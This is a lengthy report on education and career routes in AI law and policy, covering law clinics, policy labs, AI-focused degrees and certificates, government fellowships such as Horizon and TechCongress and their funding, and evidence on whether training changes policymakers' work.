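In autumn 2025 and winter 2026, three Stanford students researched and drafted an interim report for a unit of California's civil rights agency that helps communities resolve conflicts. The project did not involve AI, but Stanford Law School's *Law and Policy Lab* page is a good model for giving credit because it names the two people who prepared the report and, separately, the students who researched and drafted it.

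The results of policy-school capstones on AI from 2025–26 are harder to trace. A client may keep the report for internal use, and a public list of project titles wouldn't show whether anybody used the work. A school could partly fix this by asking each client a year later what it did with the report and publishing the answers.

No published clinic or capstone project from that year seems to have focused on frontier models or training compute. Students do write about the wider subject without a client. The Institute for Law & AI published *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer led by a Harvard law student, as a working paper. The primer advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely, and then who is best placed to prevent it, before they choose a rule. It doesn't recommend particular policies, so its influence on any one law would be hard to trace even if many legislators read it.

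### How clinics, policy labs and capstones differ

A policy lab is a course in which students from several fields do research for an outside client under a professor. Stanford Law School's *A Matter of Policy* compares the school's lab to a small think tank. Projects there usually last one quarter, and students from the whole university can join. A lab's report can look just like a clinic's, but the legal relationship with the client may differ.

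| | Clinic | Policy lab | Capstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A faculty member directly supervises students, and a licensed lawyer is responsible for legal work | A professor leads the research | A faculty adviser guides the project, and the client answers questions |
| Confidentiality | Lawyers' professional duties apply | Depends on the agreement and on whether the professor acts as the client's lawyer | Depends on the agreement with the client |
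| Credit | Counts toward the J.D.'s six practical credits | Counts toward the six only if the course meets the ABA's rules | Counts toward the policy degree |

Confidentiality matters most when a client's information could be used against it. If an AI company asked a law clinic whether it had to report an accident, attorney-client privilege would usually protect the conversation from the company's opponents in a lawsuit. If the company gave the same facts to capstone students, it might have to hand over their report. The Cyberlaw Clinic's website warns people not to send confidential information before they have a formal attorney-client relationship with the clinic.

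To earn practical credit under the ABA standard, a policy project must give students several chances to perform the work, feedback from a faculty member and a classroom component, and the credit must reflect the time and effort involved. The work must also resemble a lawyer's, so legal research for a state agency could qualify, but a general report on AI and the economy might not. The Association of American Law Schools' *Glossary for Experiential Education* (2017) acknowledges that some schools have created courses that don't fit neatly into the ABA's three types. Schools can also add their own limits. At Boston University, for example, a student can't use the same course for both practical credit and the upper-class writing requirement.

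The national minimum for law students is still six credits of experiential learning, or about 270 hours over a three-year degree at roughly 45 hours per credit. ABA Journal's *ABA Legal Ed council holds off on experiential learning recommendations* explains that a failed proposal to require twelve would have brought law closer to medicine and social work. After receiving 343 pages of comments, the council offered a softer version, which would have started no earlier than 2032 and let students earn three of the credits in their first year, but it withdrew that too. Clinical teachers supported the increase, while opponents worried about higher tuition and about part-time students with full-time jobs.

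The changes the council approved this November would keep the six-credit requirement but require fewer hours of classroom or direct faculty instruction, which could make more room for field placements. The ABA's House of Delegates still has to approve them in February, according to *ABA Accreditation Council Votes to Loosen Law School Standards* (Greenberg, 2026). Greenberg also lists Alabama and Tennessee among the states that have moved to allow law schools without ABA accreditation. A school that gave up accreditation would no longer have to require any clinic work.

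### What limits the work

Governments don't plan their work around the academic calendar. Ten of the 14 task force and subcommittee meetings that the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists for 2024 took place before the university's fall quarter began in late September, so students missed much of the early discussion. Washington's legislature meets from January for 105 days in odd years and 60 in even years, and during a session a legislator may need an amendment by the next day, before a weekly class meets again. Five of the eight students were in their final year, so they would normally have graduated well before lawmakers acted on the report's recommendation.

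Comment deadlines cause similar trouble. Most of the comment period for November's chip export rule falls during exams and winter break. Harvard partly avoids this because its law school has a winter term, when Sley worked on the NIST comment. Other clinics could hire students for the break or have one group of students hand its files to the next.

Lobbying rules affect some clinic products much more than others. Most private universities are tax-exempt charities, which federal law bars from making lobbying a substantial part of their activities. For this purpose, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, so a comment on an agency's regulation doesn't count. Neutral research generally doesn't count either, nor does testimony that a legislative committee has requested. A clinic can therefore compare five AI bills for a committee with little risk, but should get advice before running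 a campaign for one of them. Public universities may also have to follow state lobbying rules.

Student practice rules let students represent clients in court under a licensed lawyer, often only after they have completed a certain part of their degree. These rules matter less for policy work than for lawsuits, because anyone can comment on a regulation or testify at an open hearing. But a clinic that gives legal advice or files a brief still needs a lawyer to take responsibility for that work.

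The client also chooses the question. Open MIC wanted to know about risks to investors, which overlap with risks to the public but aren't the same. While a student writing a classroom policy memo can conclude that the reader's whole plan is misguided, a clinic student who thinks this can tell the client privately but then has to help it pursue its lawful goals or ask to leave the project. Working under these constraints is realistic training for legal practice, but it is a poor way to find out which AI problems deserve the most attention.

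The need for a client helps explain the lack of clinic projects on frontier AI. Many clinics serve people and nonprofits that can't afford lawyers, while frontier developers can hire the best law firms. The possible victims of a future catastrophe don't know they will be harmed and have no injury to sue over. The Institute for Law & AI has its own legal researchers, so it may not need a clinic's help. Better clients might be independent researchers who want to test models without breaking a company's terms of use, or state legislators with small staffs. A clinic would also need someone who could check the technical claims.

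Political pressure can discourage a clinic from taking a controversial client. In the late 1990s, Tulane University's environmental law clinic helped residents of a Louisiana town oppose a chemical plant. The governor and business groups objected, and in 1998 the state supreme court restricted which community groups students could represent. In 2025 a congressional committee demanded records about a Northwestern University clinic that had represented pro-Palestinian protesters, but withdrew the demand after two professors sued. AALS (2025) included protection against "political interference and outside influence" in the program of its workshop for clinic directors that year. A clinic could easily face similar pressure if it sued a major local employer over its AI system or opposed a governor's AI bill, even though AI projects may seem safer because so many are neutral surveys of the law.

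### Tracing a student's words into policy

A footnote thanking students shows that they helped, but not how much. A citation is better evidence because it identifies the document and the point it supports. In 2024 a federal judge cited a brief by Cyberlaw Clinic students and staff when dismissing X Corp.'s lawsuit against a nonprofit. The judge evidently found the brief useful, although the nonprofit might have won without it.

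*Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on federal agencies' use of AI, is the clearest example of a policy lab's work being cited in a government document. Stanford's lab produced it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. That December, the conference adopted a statement citing the report on how agencies should use AI. But the report's named authors are four professors, so readers can't tell from the citation which ideas came from students.

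In Washington, a researcher could request the students' memos and spreadsheet under the state's public records law, although exemptions for legal advice might apply. A simple program could then find every run of ten or more words they share with the report, excluding quotations from statutes. Shared mistakes would be especially strong evidence of copying. If Kogut's spreadsheet contained the same outdated test for SB 1047 as the report, the report's description very likely came from the spreadsheet.

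Matching text shows only that officials used the students' work. To learn whether the work changed a decision, the client could record its provisional view before the students deliver and again afterward. If an office planned to recommend a voluntary code but switched to a legal duty after reading the students' memo, it could note which finding led to the change. This would take perhaps an hour of an official's time. The record would also show when students persuaded a client to drop a bad idea, which leaves no trace in any law.

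There is also little measured evidence of what students learn. Hutson, who taught the Washington students, observed that they worked well together and anticipated what the client needed, which is plausible but not an independent assessment. The finished products show that a team can survey a lot of law for a real reader, but not how much each student could already do or how much a supervisor rewrote. A 2025 memo to the ABA's council found that the six-credit requirement had little effect on bar exam pass rates, but the exam has traditionally tested few of the skills that clinics teach.

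Clinics already have the material for a better test, because students write several drafts and get feedback on them. Lawyers from outside the school could score each student's first drafts of two comparable assignments, one from early in the term and one from near the end, without knowing which came first. Using only first drafts would keep the supervisor's edits out of the comparison.

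## Degrees, concentrations and certificates in AI law and policy

Students who want more than one course or clinic on AI can now earn a credential in the subject, from a six-week certificate to a master's degree. Most of these programs are new, and a few haven't admitted anyone yet. It is hard to tell from a program's name how much AI its students will study, because some schools have created new courses while others have mostly grouped existing ones.

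### What each credential takes

A noncredit certificate takes the least time. Georgetown University's *Certificate in AI Governance & Compliance* has one required course, which runs online for about six weeks. Graduate certificates carry credit and take three or four courses. Rutgers University–Newark's *AI Governance and Policy Certificate* requires nine credits, and people who aren't yet in a degree program can later count those credits toward an M.P.A. Purdue University's *Governance and Policy for AI and Data Technology Graduate Certificate* requires 12 credits, including three from POL 526.

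Within a J.D., a concentration or certificate is a set of electives that the school formally recognizes. The *Law, Artificial Intelligence & Evolving Technologies* concentration at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota requires 12 of the degree's 88 credits, at least six of them from a core list. The concentration adds no time and normally no tuition, but students give up about four other courses. The University of San Francisco's *AI & Emerging Technology Law Certificate* requires nine units, but also a practicum and a paper, so graduates have some work to show an employer.

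An LL.M. usually takes 24 credits over one academic year. At the University of Southern California (USC), tuition for the new AI degree is $86,472, and USC Gould's *Cost of Attendance* puts the total with living costs at about $117,000. CUHK LAW's *Master of Laws (LLM) in AI Law*, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, also takes 24 units but costs HK$192,000, or about $25,000. Lawyers who can't leave work for a year can take Berkeley's executive-track LL.M., either online with one summer on campus or over two summers. Its students can add a certificate in AI law and regulation, according to National Jurist's *Berkeley Law expands AI law and regulation LL.M. certificate offerings*.

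Specialist master's degrees mostly take a year. Georgia Tech's *Master of Science in International Affairs, Science, and Technology* requires 30 credits and covers AI as one topic among many. The University of Oxford's *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence* will cost £34,850 for British students and £52,630 for those from overseas. The Hertie School's degree in Berlin takes four semesters and costs €9,625 a semester, or €38,500 in total, according to My GUIDE's *Master of Data Science for Public Policy (MDS)*.

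In a dual degree, a student earns two degrees and usually counts some credits toward both. A J.D. and an M.P.P. typically take four years together instead of five, so the second degree costs one extra year of tuition and lost salary. Oxford's MSc, by contrast, is a single degree that the law faculty and the politics department teach jointly.

### Ten programs compared

Emory's concentration is mainly about law that applies to AI. Sag explains in *Emory Law’s New AI & Law Concentration* that students need 12 credits from three areas: foundational courses on law and AI, privacy and technology law, and intellectual property. They don't have to apply, and only declare their interest in their final semester.

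Boston University's certificate emphasizes practice but also covers policy and legal doctrine. According to BU Law's *Boston University School of Law To Launch Certificate in AI*, students will learn to draft complaints, motions and other documents with tools such as Harvey and Claude. BU Law lists 20 upper-level courses for the certificate this fall, and half are on policy or legal doctrine, including one on AI and national security. The program page sets no minimum number of courses from either half, so two students could earn the certificate by studying quite different subjects.

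Berkeley's planned certificate for law students would cover governance, but the school hasn't announced its requirements. The existing LL.M. certificate, which covers privacy, intellectual property, algorithmic bias and laws such as the EU AI Act, is probably the best guide to what they will be. Semafor reported that the law school had banned students from using AI to complete assignments, outline papers or even correct grammar, although they can still take courses that teach AI skills.

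The table also includes USC Gould's *LLM in AI and Technology Law*, the University of Birmingham's *MSc AI and Government*, the Hertie School's *Master of Data Science for Public Policy*, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Master of Science in Security, Technology, and International Relations (MS STAIR)*.

| Program | Focus | Required courses | Technical requirement | Frontier-AI content | First intake |
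|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, J.D. concentration | Governance, mostly through existing law | 12 credits from three areas | None listed | None named | 2026–27 |
| Berkeley, planned certificate | Governance | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Boston University, J.D. certificate | Practice | AI training in all three years | Learning to use AI tools | Optional course on national security | Fall 2026 |
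| USC, LL.M. | Governance | Fundamentals of AI, privacy law | None listed | Optional courses on AI regulation | Fall 2026 |
| CUHK, Hong Kong, LL.M. | Mostly governance | AI and common law, intellectual property, privacy, Chinese law and technology | None listed | "Strong AI" in one elective | Already open |
| Oxford, UK, MSc | Both | Law and governance, computing, group project | Computing labs, but no experience expected | Language models as a method | 2027–28 |
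| Birmingham, UK, MSc | Mostly practice, in government | Data science, programming, ethics and policy, AI for government, current topics, dissertation | Programming and machine learning | Possible in current topics | Already open |
| Hertie, Germany, master's | Practice, in policy analysis | Data science, governance and management, thesis | Data science throughout | Deep learning as an optional method | Already open |
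| Purdue, graduate certificate | Governance | Policy process, AI ethics, local to global governance | None listed | None named | Already open |
| Carnegie Mellon, international affairs master's | Governance, mainly security | Security, international relations, methods, policy writing, internship | Some technical vocabulary | Optional course on international AI governance | Announced in 2024 |

None of these programs lists frontier models, evaluations or compute governance as a required subject. Instructors may well cover them, but a student who enrolls to work on catastrophic risk has no guarantee of studying it.

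In the Carnegie Mellon degree, the amount of AI a student studies can depend heavily on which courses they choose. The degree requires 138 units, including 24 for the internship and 60 for technology courses and electives. Two of the core options and one elective have AI in their titles, at 12 units each. A student who takes all three would spend about a quarter of the degree on AI courses, but it is also possible to take none by choosing cyber conflict, space and nuclear arms control instead.

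### Two curricula up close

USC's LL.M. requires two courses, *Law and the Fundamentals of AI* and *Information Privacy Law*. Students with a foreign law degree must also take an introduction to the American legal system. All other courses are electives.

Two students could earn the same degree but be prepared for different work. One interested in governance could add *Global Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, *Administrative Law and Regulatory Policy*, *AI Ethics, Privacy and Regulation*, and a course on the technology rivalry between the United States and China. That student should then be able to advise a developer on which countries' rules apply to a model, or write a useful comment on an agency's proposed rule. The other could take patent law, venture capital and the course on AI in entertainment, and would be better prepared to negotiate a license or finance a start-up, but might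 never have read a frontier AI law closely.

NYU Law's *LLM in Competition, Innovation and Information Law Requirements 2026-27* calls for at least 16 of 24 credits in the chosen area. USC sets no such minimum for AI, and its students can earn a certificate in another field, which takes 12 units, or half the degree. USC also warns that it doesn't offer every elective each year. This matters more in an LL.M. than in a J.D., because a student there for only two semesters can't wait for a course to return.

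USC's published requirements don't include evaluating AI models, drafting legislation or working for a client. A graduate would probably understand a legal duty to test a model, but might not be able to tell whether the developer had tested it well. The degree also doesn't guarantee that a foreign lawyer can sit an American bar exam.

Oxford's MSc is more structured, with three streams. The first covers how AI affects legal and political systems and how different countries govern it. In the second, students learn about machine learning, including large language models, and practice turning legal and political problems into computational ones. The third is a group project in which students from different backgrounds identify a real problem, then design, test and present a solution. One of the two directors, Rebecca Williams, also helps run Oxford's shared course for lawyers and computer scientists.

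Graduates should be able to compare national approaches to AI, analyze who gains and loses from them politically, and discuss technical issues directly with engineers. They could also build a simple tool. They wouldn't be qualified to practice law, and students without legal training may be unable to take some of the law electives.

The project is an odd fit for a governance degree, because the solution must be "an AI or computational response". Suppose a team finds that companies underreport AI accidents because the law defines "accident" too narrowly. The obvious response is to redraft the definition, but the team would have to build something instead, such as a program that sorts incident reports. Oxford hasn't published the final assessment details, so it could still fix this by accepting a draft rule or an evaluation as a project.

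### Depth, company and a signal to employers

The best argument for a specialist program is that it gives students more time to study the subject. The four required courses in Hong Kong each meet for about three hours a week. Over a 13-week term, that comes to about 156 hours, six times as long as George Mason's 26-hour survey course.

A specialist program also gives students classmates who care about the subject. Berkeley's LL.M. certificate has drawn people from more than 40 countries, so a discussion of export controls may include someone from a country they affect. Students can also find such classmates in clubs and reading groups, but a degree that puts lawyers and data scientists on the same team makes them work together. But people who all chose the same specialty may share assumptions about AI.

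Schools emphasize what these credentials signal to employers. Emory Law's *AI and the Law concentration launches Fall 2026* (2026) says graduates will be able to show fluency in AI's legal challenges as well as interest in them. Economists have studied such signals since Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. The main lesson is that a credential is informative only if it is harder to get for people who lack the skill.

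Emory's open concentration is probably a weaker signal of knowledge than one that ends in a substantial paper, because applicants who don't know AI law well can earn it more easily. Suppose, hypothetically, that one job applicant in five knows the subject well and that 60% of those applicants hold a certificate. If only 10% of the other applicants hold one, 60% of certificate holders know the subject well. If the requirements are so easy that 30% of the others hold one, only 33% of certificate holders do. Emory's concentration still saves employers from having to judge an applicant's training from a list of courses.

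Employers also need to learn what the credential means, which takes time when every program is different. Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree focused on AI’s economic and policy*, announce a degree in AI, economics and policy that starts in September 2027. MBRSG (2026), a school of government in Dubai, presents its new master's in innovation management and AI governance as the world's first for government leaders. Both claims to be first may be true if the category is narrow enough, but an employer can't learn much about a degree from such a claim.

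A survey that Manins cites found that 28% of law firms with at least 20 lawyers had fully adopted generative AI in several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. This demand for AI skills is a good reason to take Boston University's certificate but a weaker reason to pay for a degree in AI regulation, because a firm can use AI every day without having any clients who develop it.

### Old courses, thin faculties and high fees

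Some credentials may be mostly new labels for existing courses. Sag, who teaches at Emory and advises the concentration, lists ten relevant courses for 2026–27, but only four have AI in their titles. The others include *Copyright Law*, *Privacy Law* and *Genetics & the Law*. In Sag's example of a one-year plan, four of the 13 credits are in courses named for AI. The dean, Richard Freer, said that the concentration would "formalize" teaching that the school already had.

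The reply, which resembles Easterbrook's case against internet law courses, is that AI lawyers need these older subjects. Many of the largest disputes about training data, for example, are copyright disputes. Sag also advises future company lawyers to study corporate law and antitrust. Grouping existing courses is therefore sensible if the school is open about it. An employer who sees "Artificial Intelligence and the Law Concentration" on a transcript can't tell from that title that most of the credits may have come from general courses.

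Some programs also rely on a few teachers. Three professors teach six of Emory's ten courses, so one sabbatical could remove two courses. CUHK says its electives run only if teachers are available and enough students are interested. A school can borrow teachers from other departments, as Oxford and Imperial do, or hire practitioners part time. Both are reasonable, although practitioners may have less time to keep a course up to date.

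Keeping up with changes in AI law and policy is harder for a degree than for an elective, because a professor can rewrite one syllabus over the summer but changing a degree's requirements usually takes a committee. Oxford's first MSc students will graduate in 2028 at the earliest, by which time many of today's rules will have changed. A good degree probably needs both required courses on subjects that change slowly and required courses whose content can be updated. Purdue requires a course on how governments make and carry out policy, which should last longer than any list of AI statutes. Birmingham requires a module on current topics, which keeps its title while its content changes.

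Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Carnegie Mellon offers several scholarships, but a student paying full tuition at USC spends about $3,600 per unit. General degrees can teach some of the same material for less. Columbia University's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Policy*, for example, is a 1.5-point course in the skills core for its M.P.A. and international affairs students. It covers the mathematics and programming behind common machine learning methods, and takes up less than 3% of the 54-credit international affairs degree. The course alone won't make anyone a specialist, but a student could add a governance elective and a capstone on AI without paying for a second degree.

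For a J.D. student, a concentration is usually worth having if the courses are good, since it costs little extra. An LL.M. makes most sense for foreign lawyers who want an American or Hong Kong degree anyway. A full-price specialist master's is harder to justify for someone who already has a policy degree and could learn the rest at work.

### Whether a certificate answers Berkeley's dean

Law360 Pulse reported that Berkeley's dean considers AI's effects too broad for isolated classes. The dean is right, but that alone doesn't justify a certificate, because five electives listed together on a web page are still isolated if their instructors never talk to one another.

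A certificate can help if someone is responsible for connecting its courses. Emory's concentration has a committee of advisors that includes five professors, who could agree to explain model training once and use the same AI system as an example in privacy, copyright and health law. Requiring a final paper that draws on at least two fields would also lead students to make connections themselves.

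If the dean is right, schools would have to do more than this. Professors across the curriculum would also have to cover AI in their own classes, as Johnson and Shen recommended, and that requires no credential. The same premise can also support an integrated degree. Imperial's academic director, Tommaso Valletti, defends that school's program on the grounds that AI "does not operate in isolation". The dean's argument is a good reason not to offer only a single AI seminar, but it doesn't show that a certificate is the best alternative.

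### Missing enrollment and outcome figures

None of the ten programs appears to publish both how many students it enrolls and what they do afterward. Several can't yet, because Emory's and Boston University's programs are in their first term and Oxford's has no students.

Older programs publish some indirect evidence of enrollment, outcomes and demand. Berkeley's LL.M. certificate has had participants from more than 40 countries, so at least 41 people have taken it, but the true number could be several times higher. National Jurist reports that graduates have advised technology firms, governments and nonprofits on AI policy. Many of them were already practicing lawyers, so they might have done this work without the certificate. Georgetown's first fall section had a waitlist while the second still had places, but readers can't tell how large the demand is without knowing the size of each section.

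Carnegie Mellon lists past internships at places including the Commerce Department, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list covers students of the whole institute, not just this degree, and gives no numbers or dates. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMIST Graduate Student Handbook* calls Washington's internship market "very competitive" and requires students to submit at least 25 applications by mid-April unless they accept an offer sooner. These applications and other career tasks count for 20% of the grade in the policy seminar. Students can't finish the degree without an internship, and some internships are open only to American citizens, so foreign students have fewer to choose from.

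Applicants can ask schools for better information than this, including how many people started the program, how many finished, which AI courses ran last year, and what each graduate was doing a year after graduating. A school with only 15 graduates might have to withhold some details to protect their privacy, but it could still say how many of them work on AI.

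## From the classroom to government and AI policy jobs

Few schools publish what their AI students do after graduation, so the routes into AI policy are easier to trace through employers. Legislatures, agencies, AI security institutes, international bodies, think tanks and AI companies hire for this work. Most of the jobs require general skills in law or policy as much as knowledge of AI.

### What the jobs use

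In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, is hiring a fellow who will. In other offices, whoever handles AI also handles several other subjects. Committee staff usually have more technical knowledge and write briefings that personal staff adapt to their member's priorities. A general policy degree with one or two good AI courses is therefore probably better preparation for a job in a member's office than a specialist master's.

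A single bill can create work for most of these employers. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. A staffer in a member's personal office writes the member a memo explaining the bill, and committee lawyers argue over what counts as a dangerous capability. If Congress passes it, an agency has to design the reporting form and decide what to do with the reports, while lawyers at each developer work out which events they must report. Researchers at a think tank might later check whether the reports led to any fixes.

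| Employer | Typical AI work | Most useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator's office | Memos, hearing questions, amendments | Policy memos, reading statutes |
| Legislative committee | Briefings, hearings, bill text | Drafting exercises, clinic work |
| Government agency | Rules, purchasing, enforcement | Administrative law, cost-benefit analysis |
| EU AI Office | Supervising providers of general-purpose models | The AI Act's articles, evaluation methods |
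| National AI security institute | Testing frontier models, advising ministers | Evaluation design, statistics |
| International body | Negotiating and drafting shared texts | Negotiation exercises, languages |
| Think tank | Reports and advice to officials | Research papers, capstones |
| AI company | Compliance, safety frameworks, government relations | Statutes, company law, auditing |

The EU AI Office and the national institutes are harder for many graduates to join. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which normally hires only EU citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute mainly tests models, so many of its jobs require research or engineering experience. A lawyer there would be more useful deciding what should follow from a test result than running the test. Both organizations have hired alumni of LawAI's programs.

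Think tanks often recruit through research fellowships, which give a student published work to show an employer. The fellows in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) each spent June to August on a supervised research project in AI governance. The projects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) deal more directly with specific decisions, such as how the government should evaluate frontier models before using them.

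Radzaj (2026), a barrister, argues in *What lawyers can do for AI safety* that AI safety lacks political will more than research, and that lawyers can help because they have access to legislators, judges and the media. Radzaj suggests that they draft laws, design enforcement and work out how regulators should gather evidence. These tasks closely match what law schools teach. But this work isn't always paid, and a graduate with large loans may need to earn a law firm's salary first.

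### Fellowships that place people in government

Some nonprofits pay specialists to work in government offices that couldn't easily find or afford them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported early this year that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, most of them in AI and biotechnology policy, and would place 35 more in 2026. One of its founders is Remco Zwetsloot, who compiled the 2018 syllabus on AI and international security.

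Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for the 2027 fellowship. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. Those selected train part time from January to March, mainly in how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyze policy. Rutgers tells its students that because the training is remote, they can take it if they graduate by summer 2027. In April and May the fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most start work in the summer. The host office directs the work, and Horizon pays the salary, which is $130,000 for a standard fellow.

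People with less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate usually enter the program as junior fellows, who earn a base salary of $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. A new M.P.P. graduate with no full-time experience therefore can't normally use it to go straight into Congress or an agency. Horizon also runs a nine-month virtual program, which La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertised to policy students at the University of Wisconsin.

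TechCongress recruits technologists and places them only in Congress. According to TechCongress (2026), 16 fellows arrived in Washington in January for three weeks of orientation. They learned which committees control which subjects, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing, and former fellows presented past work on algorithmic accountability and data privacy. The new fellows then spent February and March interviewing with congressional offices. Most of the university courses described here instead give policy students a short course in technology.

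TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, nine of which have AI in the job description. Others cover related subjects such as export controls and privacy. TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with each party. On this list, eight fellows work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee.

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives an earlier figure of 100%. These rates don't show how much the fellowship helped, because Horizon chooses people who want a policy career and have already passed a work test. Many of them might have found such a job anyway. It would be fairer to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection.

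### Who pays for the fellows

Horizon's early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Horizon fellows were then working for three senators who led on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, was working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI.

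Critics objected to possible conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licenses would protect the largest companies from competition.

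Zwetsloot replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that rules aimed at frontier models would cost the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Some offices added that senior staff supervised the fellows.

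The reply on screening is the least satisfying. Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that applicants didn't need any particular worldview. Even without screening, a funder can influence what Congress hears by paying for experts on one subject and not another. But Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website.

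Horizon continued to depend on one source for at least another year. In 2023, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it $11.8 million, nearly all of the grants that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists for that year. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. This rules out a grant from OpenAI, but not one from a person who owns part of an AI company.

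Fellows' connection to Open Philanthropy may now hurt them politically. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. Several Trump administration officials attacked the movement in September, as Forlini (2026) described in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. An agency that agrees with those officials may be wary of a Horizon fellow, whatever that fellow believes.

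Corporate money raises similar questions. Google.org and Microsoft support the Partnership for Public Service's AI center, which helps officials understand and use AI. Microsoft and Google sell AI to governments, so the conflict of interest is at least as direct as Horizon's. In both cases, the people being advised should know who is paying, and it would help if the money came from donors who disagree with one another.

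### A free course in 40 hours

Students can also learn the subject outside a university. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course of about 40 hours, which participants take over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance.

That is slightly less work than one credit at an American law school. The live discussions total 12 hours, compared with 26 hours of class in George Mason's survey course. But BlueDot spends all its time on the policies and institutions that affect frontier AI, and leaves out corporate compliance. A student could therefore spend more time on frontier AI at BlueDot than in a semester of a general course on AI law.

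BlueDot can also run the course several times a year, so it can replace an outdated reading within weeks. Universities have advantages too. Professors grade long papers, exams test whether students understood a statute, and a degree can qualify a graduate for jobs that no short course would. Six weeks of BlueDot's course alongside administrative law could be a very good combination for a law student whose school offers nothing on frontier AI.

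People must apply to BlueDot, but they don't need a technical qualification or an earlier course. BlueDot expects them to be ready to write and to defend their views, and some familiarity with AI helps. People willing to spend 40 hours for no credit are probably already keen on the subject, so the participants may matter as much as the curriculum in producing good discussions.

The course page lists 25 places where BlueDot alumni work, including OpenAI, the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and NATO. The list shows that BlueDot reaches people in serious jobs, but it gives no numbers, job titles or dates. An alum might have joined the Commission years before taking a course, or might work at OpenAI as an engineer. The list also covers alumni of BlueDot's courses in general, some of whom may not have taken this one. Judging this course's effect on careers would require data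 on how many people started it and what they were doing then and a year later.

### Hiring in late 2026

The federal government has become a less reliable employer for graduates. In February 2025 President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had brought people with advanced degrees into agencies since the 1970s. That November Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, put the year's departures at about 317,000 and new hires at about 68,000. These figures cover every kind of job, so they don't show how offices that work on AI fared. Some still want help, since Horizon now has a separate fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

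Congress has more openings than usual. The party in power hires most committee staff, and Democrats take the majority in January, as Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Democrats will therefore choose many of the few AI specialists in Congress, while some Republican staff look for other work. Offices may fill the best jobs before students graduate in May.

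AI companies have a more immediate deadline. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could start work a month before they know what standards to apply, so lawyers who can turn a vague commitment into a list of things to check should be useful.

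The commitments probably won't create thousands of new jobs. They are voluntary, they cover six companies, and a company could form its safety team mostly from people it already employs. Much of the auditing will also need technical specialists. The audits would create more lasting work for law and policy graduates if other developers copied them or a legislature made them compulsory.

Nobody seems to have counted AI policy jobs, so it is unclear whether schools are training too many people or too few. But the best-known routes into these jobs admit few people. Horizon and TechCongress together had about 51 places this year for applicants nationwide.

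### Whether courses change what policymakers do

A list of successful alumni can't show whether an AI governance course made them better at their jobs. If people who took the course write better AI bills than their colleagues, the course may have taught them how (a training effect), or people who were already good at it may have chosen the course (a selection effect).

An experiment in Pakistan separated officials' desire for training from whether they received it, though the subject was econometrics, which uses statistics to work out causes and effects in economic data. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied deputy ministers, who are civil servants, at a government training academy. Each official chose a high or a low probability of receiving an econometrics book instead of a self-help book, and a lottery then decided which book the official got.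 The choice showed how much officials wanted the training.

The academy was teaching remotely because of the pandemic, which made it easier to give colleagues different books, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*. Each group watched lectures by its book's author and wrote essays on the book, so extra attention can't easily explain the results. Mehmood (2022) reported, in an abstract with the same title, that the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. The group's commissioning of randomized trials for policy rose by 300%.

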